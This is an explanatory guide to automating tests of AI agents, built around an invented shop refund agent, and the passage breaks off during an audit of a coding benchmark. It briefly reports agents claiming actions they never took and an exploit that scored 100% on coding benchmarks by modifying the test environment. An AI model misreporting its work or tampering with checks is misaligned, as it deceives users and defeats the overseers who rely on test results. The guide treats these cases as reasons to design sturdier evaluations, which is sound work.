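# Automating AI system testing: choosing metrics and tests that run with little human work

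## What an automated test of an AI system consists of

An automated test gives an AI system an input, records what it does and scores the result without a person directly judging whether it is correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses this criterion to define automated evaluation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). People still decide beforehand what to test, supply or approve the questions, and choose what score is good enough. Companies run these tests while they build a product and again before each release, and outside evaluators run them to compare systems or check a developer's claims.

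In an invented example, an online shop has a refund agent on its website. An agent is an AI system that takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task. This one can look up orders, issue refunds within 30 days of purchase and pass a case to staff. Before releasing a new version, the shop tests it on 200 conversations.

### From test item to pass mark

The shop first has to name the construct, which is the property the test should measure. Here it is "handles refunds correctly". The shop then needs test items, each containing one task for the agent and whatever a grader needs to score it. In one item, a customer writes on 14 March that a kettle arrived cracked. The order record shows a purchase on 2 March for £40. The item contains the customer's opening message, the facts the customer will give if the agent asks, a copy of the order database and the expected result, which is one refund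 of £40 against that order and no other change.

The system under test is everything the customer would deal with: the language model, the shop's instructions to it, its tools and its settings. Software called the test harness gives the system the item and stores a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool replies. One attempt at one item is a run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "tasks" for items and "trials" for runs, and many engineers call a transcript a trace or trajectory.

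The next part is the grader, which decides how good the result is. For the kettle, a program check is enough. This is ordinary code that compares the order database after the run with the expected state. Checking the database matters because an agent can say it has done something it hasn't. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may announce a booking when the database holds no reservation. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the latest version of a widely used customer-service benchmark, also scores its banking tasks by the changes to a simulated database, however convincing the conversation sounds. Code is little help in judging tone or clarity, so for those the shop could use a model grader, a language model that scores the transcript against a rubric (a set of written criteria). Any grader can accept a bad result (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail).

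A metric then turns the verdicts into a number. Suppose 184 of the 200 conversations pass, a pass rate of 92%. In 13 of the 16 failures, the agent handed the case to staff needlessly, and in the other three it refunded an order more than 30 days old. A needless handoff wastes a little staff time, while a late refund gives away money. The pass rate counts both kinds of failure equally, so the shop also counts late refunds separately.

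The last part is the pass mark, for example at least 95% of conversations and no late refunds. The new version misses both. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a testing scheme for agents in finance, also keeps its metrics separate and calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Setting them first matters because a team that has already seen 92% can easily argue that 90% was enough.

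### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over unchanged

The agent can be compared with an older piece of shop software, a function that takes an order date and a price and returns the refund due. The tester works out the correct refund and runs the function once. If the figures match, the function passes, and it will keep passing unless someone edits it.

A single run of an AI agent is only a sample of its behavior, because the agent may pass an item once and fail it later with nothing changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in software engineering and notes that a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure is a real defect or the result of random sampling. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero does not remove the variation.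 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model offered the setting. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. Some of the remaining variation comes from sources a tester cannot control, such as rounding differences that depend on how many other requests the provider's servers are handling.

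Many different results can also be right. If a customer asks for a refund 41 days after purchase, the agent might decline and explain the rule, or it might pass the case to staff, and the shop would accept either, in any number of wordings. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued": the check has to admit a range of good results and still catch the bad ones. People who write items do not always foresee the range. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. (Whether an airline would call that a success is another matter.)

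Sometimes nobody knows the right answer in advance. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) defines a test oracle as the source of information used to decide whether a test has passed, and the test oracle problem as the difficulty of deciding this. Under these guidelines, the oracle can be a written specification, a similar program or a human expert. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, calls labelled data the most natural oracle, but adds that benchmark makers can't keep up with new AI applications. Some labels also don't exist until someone makes a decision. Suppose a customer asks for a refund at 11:50 p.m. on the last day of a 30-day refund window, and an agent opens the order at 12:05 a.m. If the shop's policy doesn't cover this case, testers have nothing to compare the agent's action with until a manager rules on it.

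A language model could propose the missing answer. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) warns that two checks may look the same in code although one encodes a written rule and the other encodes only the model's guess. Answer keys written by people can also be wrong. An audit of the first version of τ-bench, Sierra's benchmark, found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong expected results and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the agents they tested, so some of the apparent agent failures were due to faults in the test. Sierra has since corrected expected actions in its airline, retail and telecom tasks, largely in response to outside audits.

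When no trustworthy answer exists, a tester can check rules that every acceptable output must obey. A tester can also use a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published the 2020 guidelines as a technical report, TR 29119-11, before chatbots were common. The report names the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI. Parts of it are now dated, though its definitions are less so. One chapter covers ways to count how many of a neural network's units a set of tests activates, which a shop that rents its model over the internet cannot measure. In November 2025 the two bodies published a technical specification, TS 42119-2, titled *Overview of testing AI systems*. It applies the 29119 series, their general standards for testing software, to AI systems. Testers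 first identify what could go wrong with a system, then choose their test practices based on those risks. The shop would test thoroughly for wrongly paid refunds and leaked home addresses, and very little for clumsy greetings.

### Robustness, repeatability and reproducibility

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Since nobody can test every circumstance, a tester picks particular perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input, the tools or the surroundings, and measures how well performance holds up. The shop might add misspellings to customers' messages, make the order-lookup tool time out, or change the format of the dates it returns.

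Rabanser and colleagues distinguish robustness from consistency, which concerns repeated runs under identical conditions. A tester needs to measure both. If the refund agent's pass rate drops from 92% to 88% on misspelt messages, the shop cannot attribute the drop to the misspellings until it knows how much the rate varies between identical runs.

Repeatability is how consistent a result is when the same team reruns the same test on the same setup. Reproducibility is how consistent it is when the team or the setup changes. These terms have conflicting definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A reproduced result is now one that a different team obtains with the original setup, and a replicated result is one that a different team obtains with its own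 setup. Measurement science uses reproducibility more broadly. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French university AgroParisTech, applies it to measurements with different operators in different locations. The broad sense suits AI testing because a second team seldom has exactly the same setup.

Repeatability can be poor even on published benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reran one configuration of a 95-task benchmark for tool-using agents 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent took different paths each time, and the grader was also unstable because it used a language model to write new scoring criteria for every task on every run. On such a test, a five-point leaderboard gap between two agents would mean little if each had run only once.

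A stable total can hide the same problem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) kept the questions and answers fixed and repeated only the model's grading. The total moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. A shop that needs only the overall pass rate could accept that. If its engineers use the list of failed conversations to choose what to fix, they may spend a week on failures that the next run would not reproduce. Repeatable results can also be wrong, because a program check with a wrong expected answer gives the same wrong verdict every time.

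### Testing the model and testing the system

The model is only one part of the system the shop's customers use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it, with its own documents, filters and tools. The same weakness takes a different form in each. A model on its own might invent a historical fact, while in a customer-service system it might invent a refund policy, pay the wrong refund or claim to have paid one when it has not.

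The shop therefore learns little about its refund agent from a high score on a public benchmark, because the benchmark contains neither the shop's 30-day rule nor its order database. A test result also applies only to the combination of parts tested. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the software around it together. Changing the model, rewording the instructions or renaming a field in the order tool creates a new system to test. Changing the hosting company may also do so, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

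Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system the way users do, with the same tools and filters, so that the results hold for real users. It also advises isolating the test from live services. A refund agent, for example, should work on a copy of the order database and move no real money.

When a test of the whole system fails, the result doesn't show which part caused the failure. If the agent refunds a 41-day-old order, the model may have miscounted the days, or the lookup tool may have returned the delivery date instead of the purchase date. The final database is identical in both cases, so finding the cause requires the transcript or a separate test of the tool.

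### How much to automate

Automation comes in degrees, and the shop can choose separately for the inputs, the execution, the scoring and the release decision.

For inputs, staff can write the customers' messages, adapt old ones from the support log, or have a language model play the customer. The last option is cheap and can sustain a conversation of any length, but it changes what the test measures. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then asked people to play the customer in 18 of those tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three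 of five attempts, its success rate with people was 39.0%. The first gap may be partly luck, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task that it sometimes completes, and each difficulty level had only three tasks. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks, and it should worry a shop because the simulated customers made the agent look better than it was on those tasks.

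Execution is the easiest part to automate. The participants in that study were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that pace, a person would need about 30 hours to work through the shop's 200 items once. A harness can run many conversations in parallel and restore the database after each.

Scoring needs more thought. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that automating a test pulls it towards whatever a machine can score easily, and wants evaluators to treat the decision to automate as an explicit step in the design. For the refund agent, a few lines of code can count late refunds, but a person has to judge whether a customer understood why the shop refused one. A team in a hurry will count late refunds and, after a few months, may treat that count as a full measure of "handles refunds correctly".

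The release decision can also be automated with a release gate, a rule that blocks a new version unless its scores meet a set standard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot stage. The shop could automate only rejection, so that a single late refund blocks a version, and have a manager read some of the transcripts before approving a version that passes. A false fail would then delay the release by a day, and the manager would have a chance to catch a false pass before it cost the shop any money.

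## Deciding which properties to test automatically

The choice of what to automate starts with the decision that the test will inform. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators who are short of time or money to first settle what the decision is, who will make it, and which results would change the next step (summarised in UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

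For the refund agent, the decision might be whether the head of customer service should replace the current version on Monday. The answer would change if a refund were late, but not if a greeting were slightly stiff. If the finance director instead wanted to know how much the agent's mistakes cost, the shop would need a figure in pounds rather than a pass rate.

The decision also determines which errors matter most. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. A company afraid of missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of strong candidates that the software selects, while one that mainly wants to keep weak candidates out should look at precision, the share of selected candidates who are strong.

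### Defining the construct

"Handles refunds correctly" is still too vague to test, because two engineers could build quite different tests from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the property of interest. If the shop's test has high construct validity, an agent that scores well handles refunds well, but if validity is low, the score may be irrelevant or misleading.

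A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

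Bean and colleagues recommend a precise definition that states what it excludes and splits the property into parts, each with its own score. The shop could write: "When a customer asks for a refund on an order from our website, the agent confirms who the customer is, reaches the outcome our policy requires and explains it truthfully and politely." It would exclude exchanges and telephone orders. From this definition, and from what staff know goes wrong, the shop draws up eight requirements:

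- correct amount
- no refund after 30 days
- identity checked first
- same outcome when the customer words the request differently
- recovery from a tool timeout
- accurate explanation
- suitable tone
- fairness in unusual cases

A test can still leave out part of the property it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The shop would make the same mistake if it took all 200 conversations from cases that staff had closed with a single reply.

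A test can also measure a skill it wasn't meant to measure. About 21% of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format, which is itself hard for some models to produce. If the shop's code searched each reply for "£40.00", it would fail an agent that paid the right sum and wrote "forty pounds".

### What official guidance recommends

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft covers setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the practices preliminary and says they are mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

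NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version. The Network still linked to the draft in July, and NIST's list of AI announcements included no final version in early December. The list is weak evidence because it also seems to omit the January draft.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. According to the draft, they are less effective where the judgement is subjective, conditions keep changing or a person takes part in the task. Evaluators should also document whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or only through a proxy that is easier to measure.

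Some comments on the draft apply directly to the refund agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team that wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective. It argues that current benchmarks measure almost only accuracy, which treats a badly formatted answer and an unauthorised purchase as equal failures. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups, argues that the highest-stakes choice is what to measure. A team can run an evaluation flawlessly and miss the most serious harms because nobody included them in the objectives.

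The Network completed its own best-practice document in July 2026. It builds on the NIST draft, and its advice on constructs closely follows Bean and colleagues' checklist. It is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests, so it does not explain how to build new ones. It also does not cover agents, though the Network says that many of the practices apply to them. The shop is building its own test for an agent, so it can use the document's principles but not the whole method.

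The most useful principle for the shop is the Network's warning that automation favours properties that a machine can easily score, so a proxy may replace the property that matters. The figures from Bean and colleagues are consistent with this. About 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, in which code compares an answer with a stored one, and 41% used only exact matching. Only 13% used human ratings. These figures don't prove that benchmark makers chose their subjects for ease of scoring, since many worthwhile questions have one right answer.

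Companies testing their own products seem to need human or model graders more often. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot, run from Singapore, that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that human review and model graders were the most popular ways to score results. Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data, except to test content safety in applications open to the public.

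The Network also wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It recommends making automation an explicit choice, which the shop can do by writing one page before anyone writes a grader. The page would list who or what will score each requirement, why, and what the score will leave out.

### Questions to ask of each requirement

To fill in that page, the shop can ask five questions about each requirement.

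If someone can write down a correct result before the run, a program check is usually the best grader, because it costs little to run and grades the same output the same way every time. The correct result can be a rule, such as "No refund more than 30 days after purchase", which code can apply to any order. It can also be a list of acceptable results. If the shop would accept either a polite refusal or a handoff to staff, the test item can list both.

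**Do competent people agree on what counts as correct?** To find out, two experienced staff members can grade the same 30 transcripts separately. If they mostly agree, the shop can put their shared standard into a rubric and consider using a model grader. If they disagree, they should go through the cases together. They may find a gap in the policy, which a manager can close. Or they may find that they have different ideas of good service, in which case a model grader's score would only hide the disagreement.

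**Is checking easier than doing?** Whoever writes the kettle item works out the £40 refund once, and after that code only has to compare two numbers. But to judge whether the agent was right to make an exception for a customer in hardship, a grader has to decide the whole case again. A model grader could make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model. The shop should give that work to a person or find a narrower question for the model grader.

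**How often must the test run?** Suppose a person needs three minutes per transcript to judge one requirement, so scoring 200 transcripts takes ten hours. A program check that takes six hours to write and try out saves time on the first test. A model grader might take 30 hours, most of it spent writing the rubric and comparing verdicts with those of staff, which is as long as scoring three tests by hand. If the shop runs the test once a year, reading the transcripts may be the better use of time.

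The tests also need upkeep. If the shop shortened its refund window to 14 days, someone would have to revise many of the expected results. If a test uses a model as its grader, the provider may withdraw that model, and the test then stops working until the team has found and checked a replacement. NFHA ran into this problem in a trial evaluation of AI housing recommendations.

**How much harm would a false pass do?** The AI Verify Foundation notes that people tolerate less error in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot. The harm also varies between errors by the same agent. A late refund loses the shop about £40, but if the agent gives a customer's home address to a stranger, nobody can undo it. Serious harm is a reason to use more than one grader. It is not in itself a reason to avoid automation, since code can check every conversation and a person will probably manage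 only a sample. The harm also depends on how the shop uses the agent. If staff approve each refund before the money leaves, they can catch an error that the test missed. The Princeton University researchers similarly say that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too little for one that acts alone.

### Sorting the refund agent's requirements

Applied to the eight requirements, the questions give this division of work:

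| Requirement | Main grader | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amount | Program | Work out the expected amount for each item |
| No refund after 30 days | Program | Rule on cases at the deadline |
| Identity checked first | Program | Read all failures and a sample of passes |
| Same outcome when reworded | Program | Confirm that both wordings mean the same |
| Recovery from a tool timeout | Program | Decide when the agent should stop retrying |
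| Accurate explanation | Model grader | Grade a sample to check the model grader |
| Suitable tone | Model grader | Grade a sample and settle borderline cases |
| Fairness in unusual cases | Person | Judge every case |

The correct amount is the easiest property to assign, and it is worth scoring separately. On τ-bench, Sierra's customer-service benchmark, Princeton University researchers had a language model check transcripts against a list of constraints. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, and they point out that the overall accuracy score would not have revealed this. The shop can find the same errors with code if it counts wrong amounts separately from other failures.

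Code checks the 30-day rule by subtracting one date from another. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on this check, so the shop also has to look at the agent's results on items where a refund is due.

The refund looks the same in the final database whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity first, so code has to read the transcript and confirm that a successful identity check came before the agent opened the order. This works if the agent checks identity through a tool. If it asks for a postcode in the chat and judges the reply itself, a model grader would have to interpret the conversation. The shop would do better to move the check into a tool, which would make the agent safer and easier to test. Staff should also read some of the passes, because a false pass here could expose a customer's data.

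Rewording calls for a test based on a metamorphic relation, in this case that two messages with the same meaning should lead to the same refund. Code compares only the refunds, not the wording of the replies. But people have to approve each pair of messages as having the same meaning. "The kettle arrived cracked" and "the kettle is cracked" look alike, but only the first says that the damage happened before delivery.

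To test recovery from a timeout, the harness makes the refund tool fail and code counts the payments. The customer goes unpaid if the tool fails before paying and the agent gives up without telling anyone, and is paid twice if the tool fails after paying and the agent simply tries again. The Princeton University researchers found that agents often handled timeouts and malformed tool replies well but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. If its budget is limited, the shop should therefore write more reworded items than timeout items.

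An accurate explanation can take many forms, so there is no single correct reply to write down. Still, staff with the order record and the policy would rarely disagree about whether "you bought this 41 days ago and our limit is 30" is true. A model grader is therefore a reasonable choice, and it should receive the same record and policy and check each factual statement. The shop should note on its page that this score doesn't measure whether the customer understood the explanation.

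Staff will agree less often about tone. Most would fail a reply that blames the customer, but they may disagree on whether three apologies are too many. A false pass does little harm, so a model grader can check for clear breaches while someone reads a sample each month.

Fairness in unusual cases meets almost none of the criteria for automatic testing. Suppose a customer spent the last two weeks of the refund window in hospital and writes on day 34. The policy doesn't cover this situation, two managers might decide differently, and anyone judging the agent's decision has to decide the case themselves. A person should score such cases, probably not an engineer alone, since NFHA recommends involving legal and compliance staff when a team sets its objectives.

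Part of fairness does suit automation. NFHA wants evaluators to look for disparate treatment, which means different outputs for identical inputs when only a protected characteristic, such as race, changes. The shop could send the hospital case under names associated with different ethnic groups and let code compare the outcomes. Matching outcomes would not show that the decision was fair, because the agent might be equally harsh to everyone. In NFHA's housing evaluation, automated scoring also missed invented content and faulty prompt templates, which people found when they audited the raw data. (The letter gives no count of these failures.)

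The sorting can change as managers settle unclear cases. Once a manager rules on the hospital case and writes the ruling into the policy, similar cases have an expected outcome that code can check.

Code now scores five of the eight requirements, and averaging all eight scores can hide a decline in the other three. If a new version rises from 90% to 96% on those five and falls from 80% to 72% on the other three, the average still rises from 86.25% to 87%. Even with accurate graders, the shop would be rewarding what is easy to score, so the head of customer service should see all eight scores separately.

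### Noticing a poor proxy

Suppose the shop decides that a model grader for explanations is too expensive and instead has code check each reply for the words "30 days". The first score is 71%, so the engineers tell the agent to mention the rule every time. Three releases later the score is 97%, but complaints about refund explanations have stayed at around 14 a month, with the same number of conversations. Staff also rate 50 transcripts from each release without knowing which release they came from, and the average stays at 3.6 out of 5. The agent now recites the refund window to people whose refund it has already approved and who only asked when the money would arrive.

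This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that NIST applies the law to AI evaluation in a draft and warns that tuning a system to a benchmark may reveal little about its real-world performance.

The shop can notice the problem only if it collects a second measure that the engineers are not trying to raise, starting early enough to have a baseline. Complaints matter most to the business, but they are slow and noisy. With about 14 a month, chance alone will often move the count by three or four, so one flat month means little. A bad week at the courier company could also push complaints up while the agent was improving. Expert ratings arrive sooner, and because staff rate the same transcripts that the code scored, the shop can look at the ones where the two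 scores differ.

If the score rises but the ratings don't, someone should read the transcripts that passed the code's check but got poor ratings from staff. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar analysis of failures, and say the benchmark may need to change when failures stem from something other than the target property. Here, a few transcripts would show that the code rewards mentioning the rule even when the explanation is inaccurate or doesn't answer the customer's question. The shop should then drop the keyword score and either pay for the model grader or have staff score a smaller sample. Telling the agent to mention the rule less often would lower the score, but the shop still wouldn't be measuring whether the agent's explanations were accurate.

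## Scoring results with program checks

Code can score the refund agent by checking what it tells the customer, the final state of the database or the record of its actions. To choose a check, the shop has to work out which of these would differ between a good result and a bad one.

### Matching a known answer

Exact matching against a stored answer is the simplest check. It suits questions with a short, undisputed answer, such as the number of days since a customer bought a kettle. GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, uses this check but, according to Rabanser and colleagues, allows some variation in formatting.

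Before comparing answers, the code has to extract the agent's answer from the reply and normalise both answers, which means putting them in the same form. If the shop wants to check the amount the agent promised and the reply is "I've refunded £40 of your £52.50 order", code that takes the last amount will read £52.50 and fail a correct answer. Normalising should turn "£40", "40.00 GBP" and "forty pounds" into 4,000 pence. But if the code just deletes punctuation and currency signs, "£40.00" and "£4,000" both become 4000, and an agent that promised a hundred times too much will pass.

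Reading the amount from the call to the refund tool is safer, because it is already a number there. This checks what the agent paid but not what it told the customer, so a shop that cares about both needs two checks.

A matching answer also doesn't show how the agent reached it. If every stored answer is either "yes" or "no", an agent that guesses will be right about half the time.

### Validating the format

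A format check tests whether a result has the right structure. For a refund request, code might confirm that the text is valid JSON (a common format for structured data) and that it contains an order number and a positive amount. The payment software can read a request that passes this check, but the request may still be wrong, such as a £400 refund for a £40 kettle.

Format checks are useful when another program will read the output. They should have their own score and require only what the task requires. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write program checks. One model's check for a booking cancellation required the raw text of the agent's tool call to be valid JSON, although the task did not. The check rejected all 20 wrong results, but also all seven correct ones.

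### Running unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the output. Unit tests are the usual choice for scoring agents that write software. The refund agent doesn't write software, but the shop can unit-test the tools it calls. For example, tests of the function that decides whether an order is refundable could use one order that is 30 days old and one that is 31 days old.

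Passing a set of tests shows that the code works on the inputs tested. For example, a fault that appears only for orders placed in another time zone will go unnoticed until someone writes a test for it. Project maintainers also reject some code that passes every test.

The tests also have to run somewhere the agent can't alter. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exploit scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify.

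### Comparing the database with the expected state

When an agent's job is to change records, the records are usually the best evidence of whether it succeeded. The test harness copies the database before the run, lists every difference afterwards and compares that list with the expected changes. The code should ignore values that vary between correct runs, such as a refund's reference number and time of payment, and fail the run for any other mismatch. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks in business software, scores agents on such differences.

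Zhang and colleagues recommend checking requirements against the database wherever possible and using the transcript, which is easier to fake, only for what the database can't show.

A check's expected values must come from outside the run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that many automatically extracted checks tested only whether an agent's outputs agreed with each other. In the shop, such a check might compare the refund with the amount in the confirmation email and pass an agent that wrongly wrote £400 in both. The paper's fix was to replace values computed during the run with known correct ones.

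When the correct result is no change to the database, an agent that fails to run can pass a check of the final database. For example, if a customer asks for a refund after 41 days and the agent should refuse, the database will be as expected even if the agent crashes on the first message. The check should therefore also require a reply to the customer or a handoff to staff.

Some faults hardly affect the database. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inverted a retail agent's escalation rule. Over 50 generated scenarios, the pass rate fell by 20 points when only a model grader scored the conversations. It fell by 10 points when the score also included checks of the final state, which is too little to rule out chance. The test was small and covered only one planted fault, but the shop could expect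 a similar result if its agent started giving customers false reasons for correct decisions.

### Checking the sequence of actions

A program can check the shop's rule that the agent must check identity before opening an order. The code should confirm that the two actions happened in that sequence and that both concern the same customer. Checks like this suit requirements where the sequence of events matters in itself, or where some action is forbidden whatever the outcome.

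A check that requires the exact actions the test's author had in mind can reject correct results. Yin and colleagues found a similar problem in a model-written check for a task that involved handling a customer's request about a credit card. The check allowed only the tools on a list, which left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine correct results included that lookup, so the check rejected them.

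A better method is to state which actions depend on which others. *DetourBench* (2026) represents each task as a graph of these dependencies. In one freight-dispatch task, the agent must consult ten resources before it can carry out a review, and the shortest correct route takes 20 actions. Because this minimum is known, code can count an agent's unnecessary steps without failing the agent for taking them.

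The shop can be strict about actions that change data and lenient about lookups. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' actions on τ-bench with the reference solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing data-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Part of the gap arises because τ-bench scores the final database, which lookups don't change. Still, the shop has reason to treat the two differently, because a second refund costs it money and a few extra lookups rarely matter to a customer.

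### Measuring similarity to a reference text

Similarity measures score a text by how much it has in common with a reference text. The best known, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, count shared words and phrases.

These measures are a poor way to judge whether a reply is true. Suppose the reference is "We have refunded £40 to your card." A simple overlap score is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reply "We have not refunded £40 to your card" scores 0.93, while "The £40 is on its way back to you" scores 0.25. Newer measures compare meaning instead of words and would score the second reply higher, but they can still give a sentence and its negation similar scores.

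A similarity score is reasonable where the wording is fixed, such as a legal notice that the agent must repeat. The shop could also use it to find replies that differ greatly from those of the previous version and send them to staff.

### Scoring without a known answer

The shop's support log has thousands of old conversations, and nobody has worked out the correct refund for most of them. Metamorphic relations make these conversations usable without stored answers, because code compares the agent's results on an original input and a changed version of it. ISO/IEC call the original the source test case and the changed version the follow-up test case.

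Here are three relations for the refund agent, written in Python. The function `run_agent` runs the agent on a fresh copy of the database and returns the total refunded in pence. `usual_refund` takes the median refund from five runs, since any single run may be unusual.

```python
from datetime import timedelta
from statistics import median

def usual_refund(item):
    return median(run_agent(item) for _ in range(5))

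# 1. Changing the customer's name must not change the amount.
def same_after_renaming(item):
    renamed = item.with_customer_name("Amina Yusuf")
    return usual_refund(renamed) == usual_refund(item)

# 2. Doubling the price paid must double the refund.
def doubles_with_price(item):
    dearer = item.with_price(2 * item.price)
    return usual_refund(dearer) == 2 * usual_refund(item)

# 3. Making the purchase older must not increase the refund.
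def no_gain_from_age(item):
    older = item.with_purchase_date(item.purchase_date - timedelta(days=20))
    return usual_refund(older) <= usual_refund(item)
```

Most of the work is making the changed input realistic. The new name has to appear in the customer's messages, the account and the order record, or the agent will rightly refuse because the identity check fails. The price has to change everywhere too.

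The relation must also be true. If refunds above £100 need a manager's approval, doubling a £60 price can correctly reduce the automatic refund to nothing, so the shop should apply the second relation only to orders of up to £50.

An agent that refuses every request passes all three relations, because its refund is always zero. So does an agent that always pays back half the price. The relations can reveal that something is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that the amounts are right, and the shop still needs items with known answers. The median also hides an agent that pays the wrong amount in one run out of five. And the method is expensive: even if the harness reuses the results for the original conversation, three relations take 20 runs per conversation. (The same pairs of inputs can later supply a robustness score.)

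Another option is to compare two systems on the same input. ISO/IEC call this back-to-back or differential testing, and they call the second system a pseudo-oracle, meaning an independently developed variant that supplies the expected results. The refund function from the shop's older software is a good candidate. The shop could run the agent and the function on 1,000 past orders. If they disagree on 30, staff need to examine only those 30 to see which system was wrong, or whether the policy allows both answers.

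Agreement is only limited evidence that the answer is right, because both systems may make the same mistake. If each is wrong on 5% of orders, both will be wrong on one order in 400 if their errors are independent, but on one in 20 if they always fail on the same orders. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents built on language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. A second agent built on the same model would therefore be a poor comparison. Comparing the refund agent with its previous version can show what has changed, but not which version is right.

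Comparing two systems works best when one is correct by definition. In ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, an agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that does the same things. Tests based on the original program then grade the copy, as Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains. Any difference in the tested behavior counts as an error in the copy, even if the original has a bug.

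### When the checks are wrong

The coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro shows how many faulty checks can survive in a test that people trust. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects. The agent must add a feature, and its code must pass tests of that feature without breaking existing features. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

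An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents checked each task several times, inspecting the project's files, running tests and studying failed attempts, before a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so neither would have counted any broken tasks among them.

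OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- overly strict tests, which require details that the instructions don't mention
- underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer
- misleading prompts, which point towards the wrong behavior or contradict the tests
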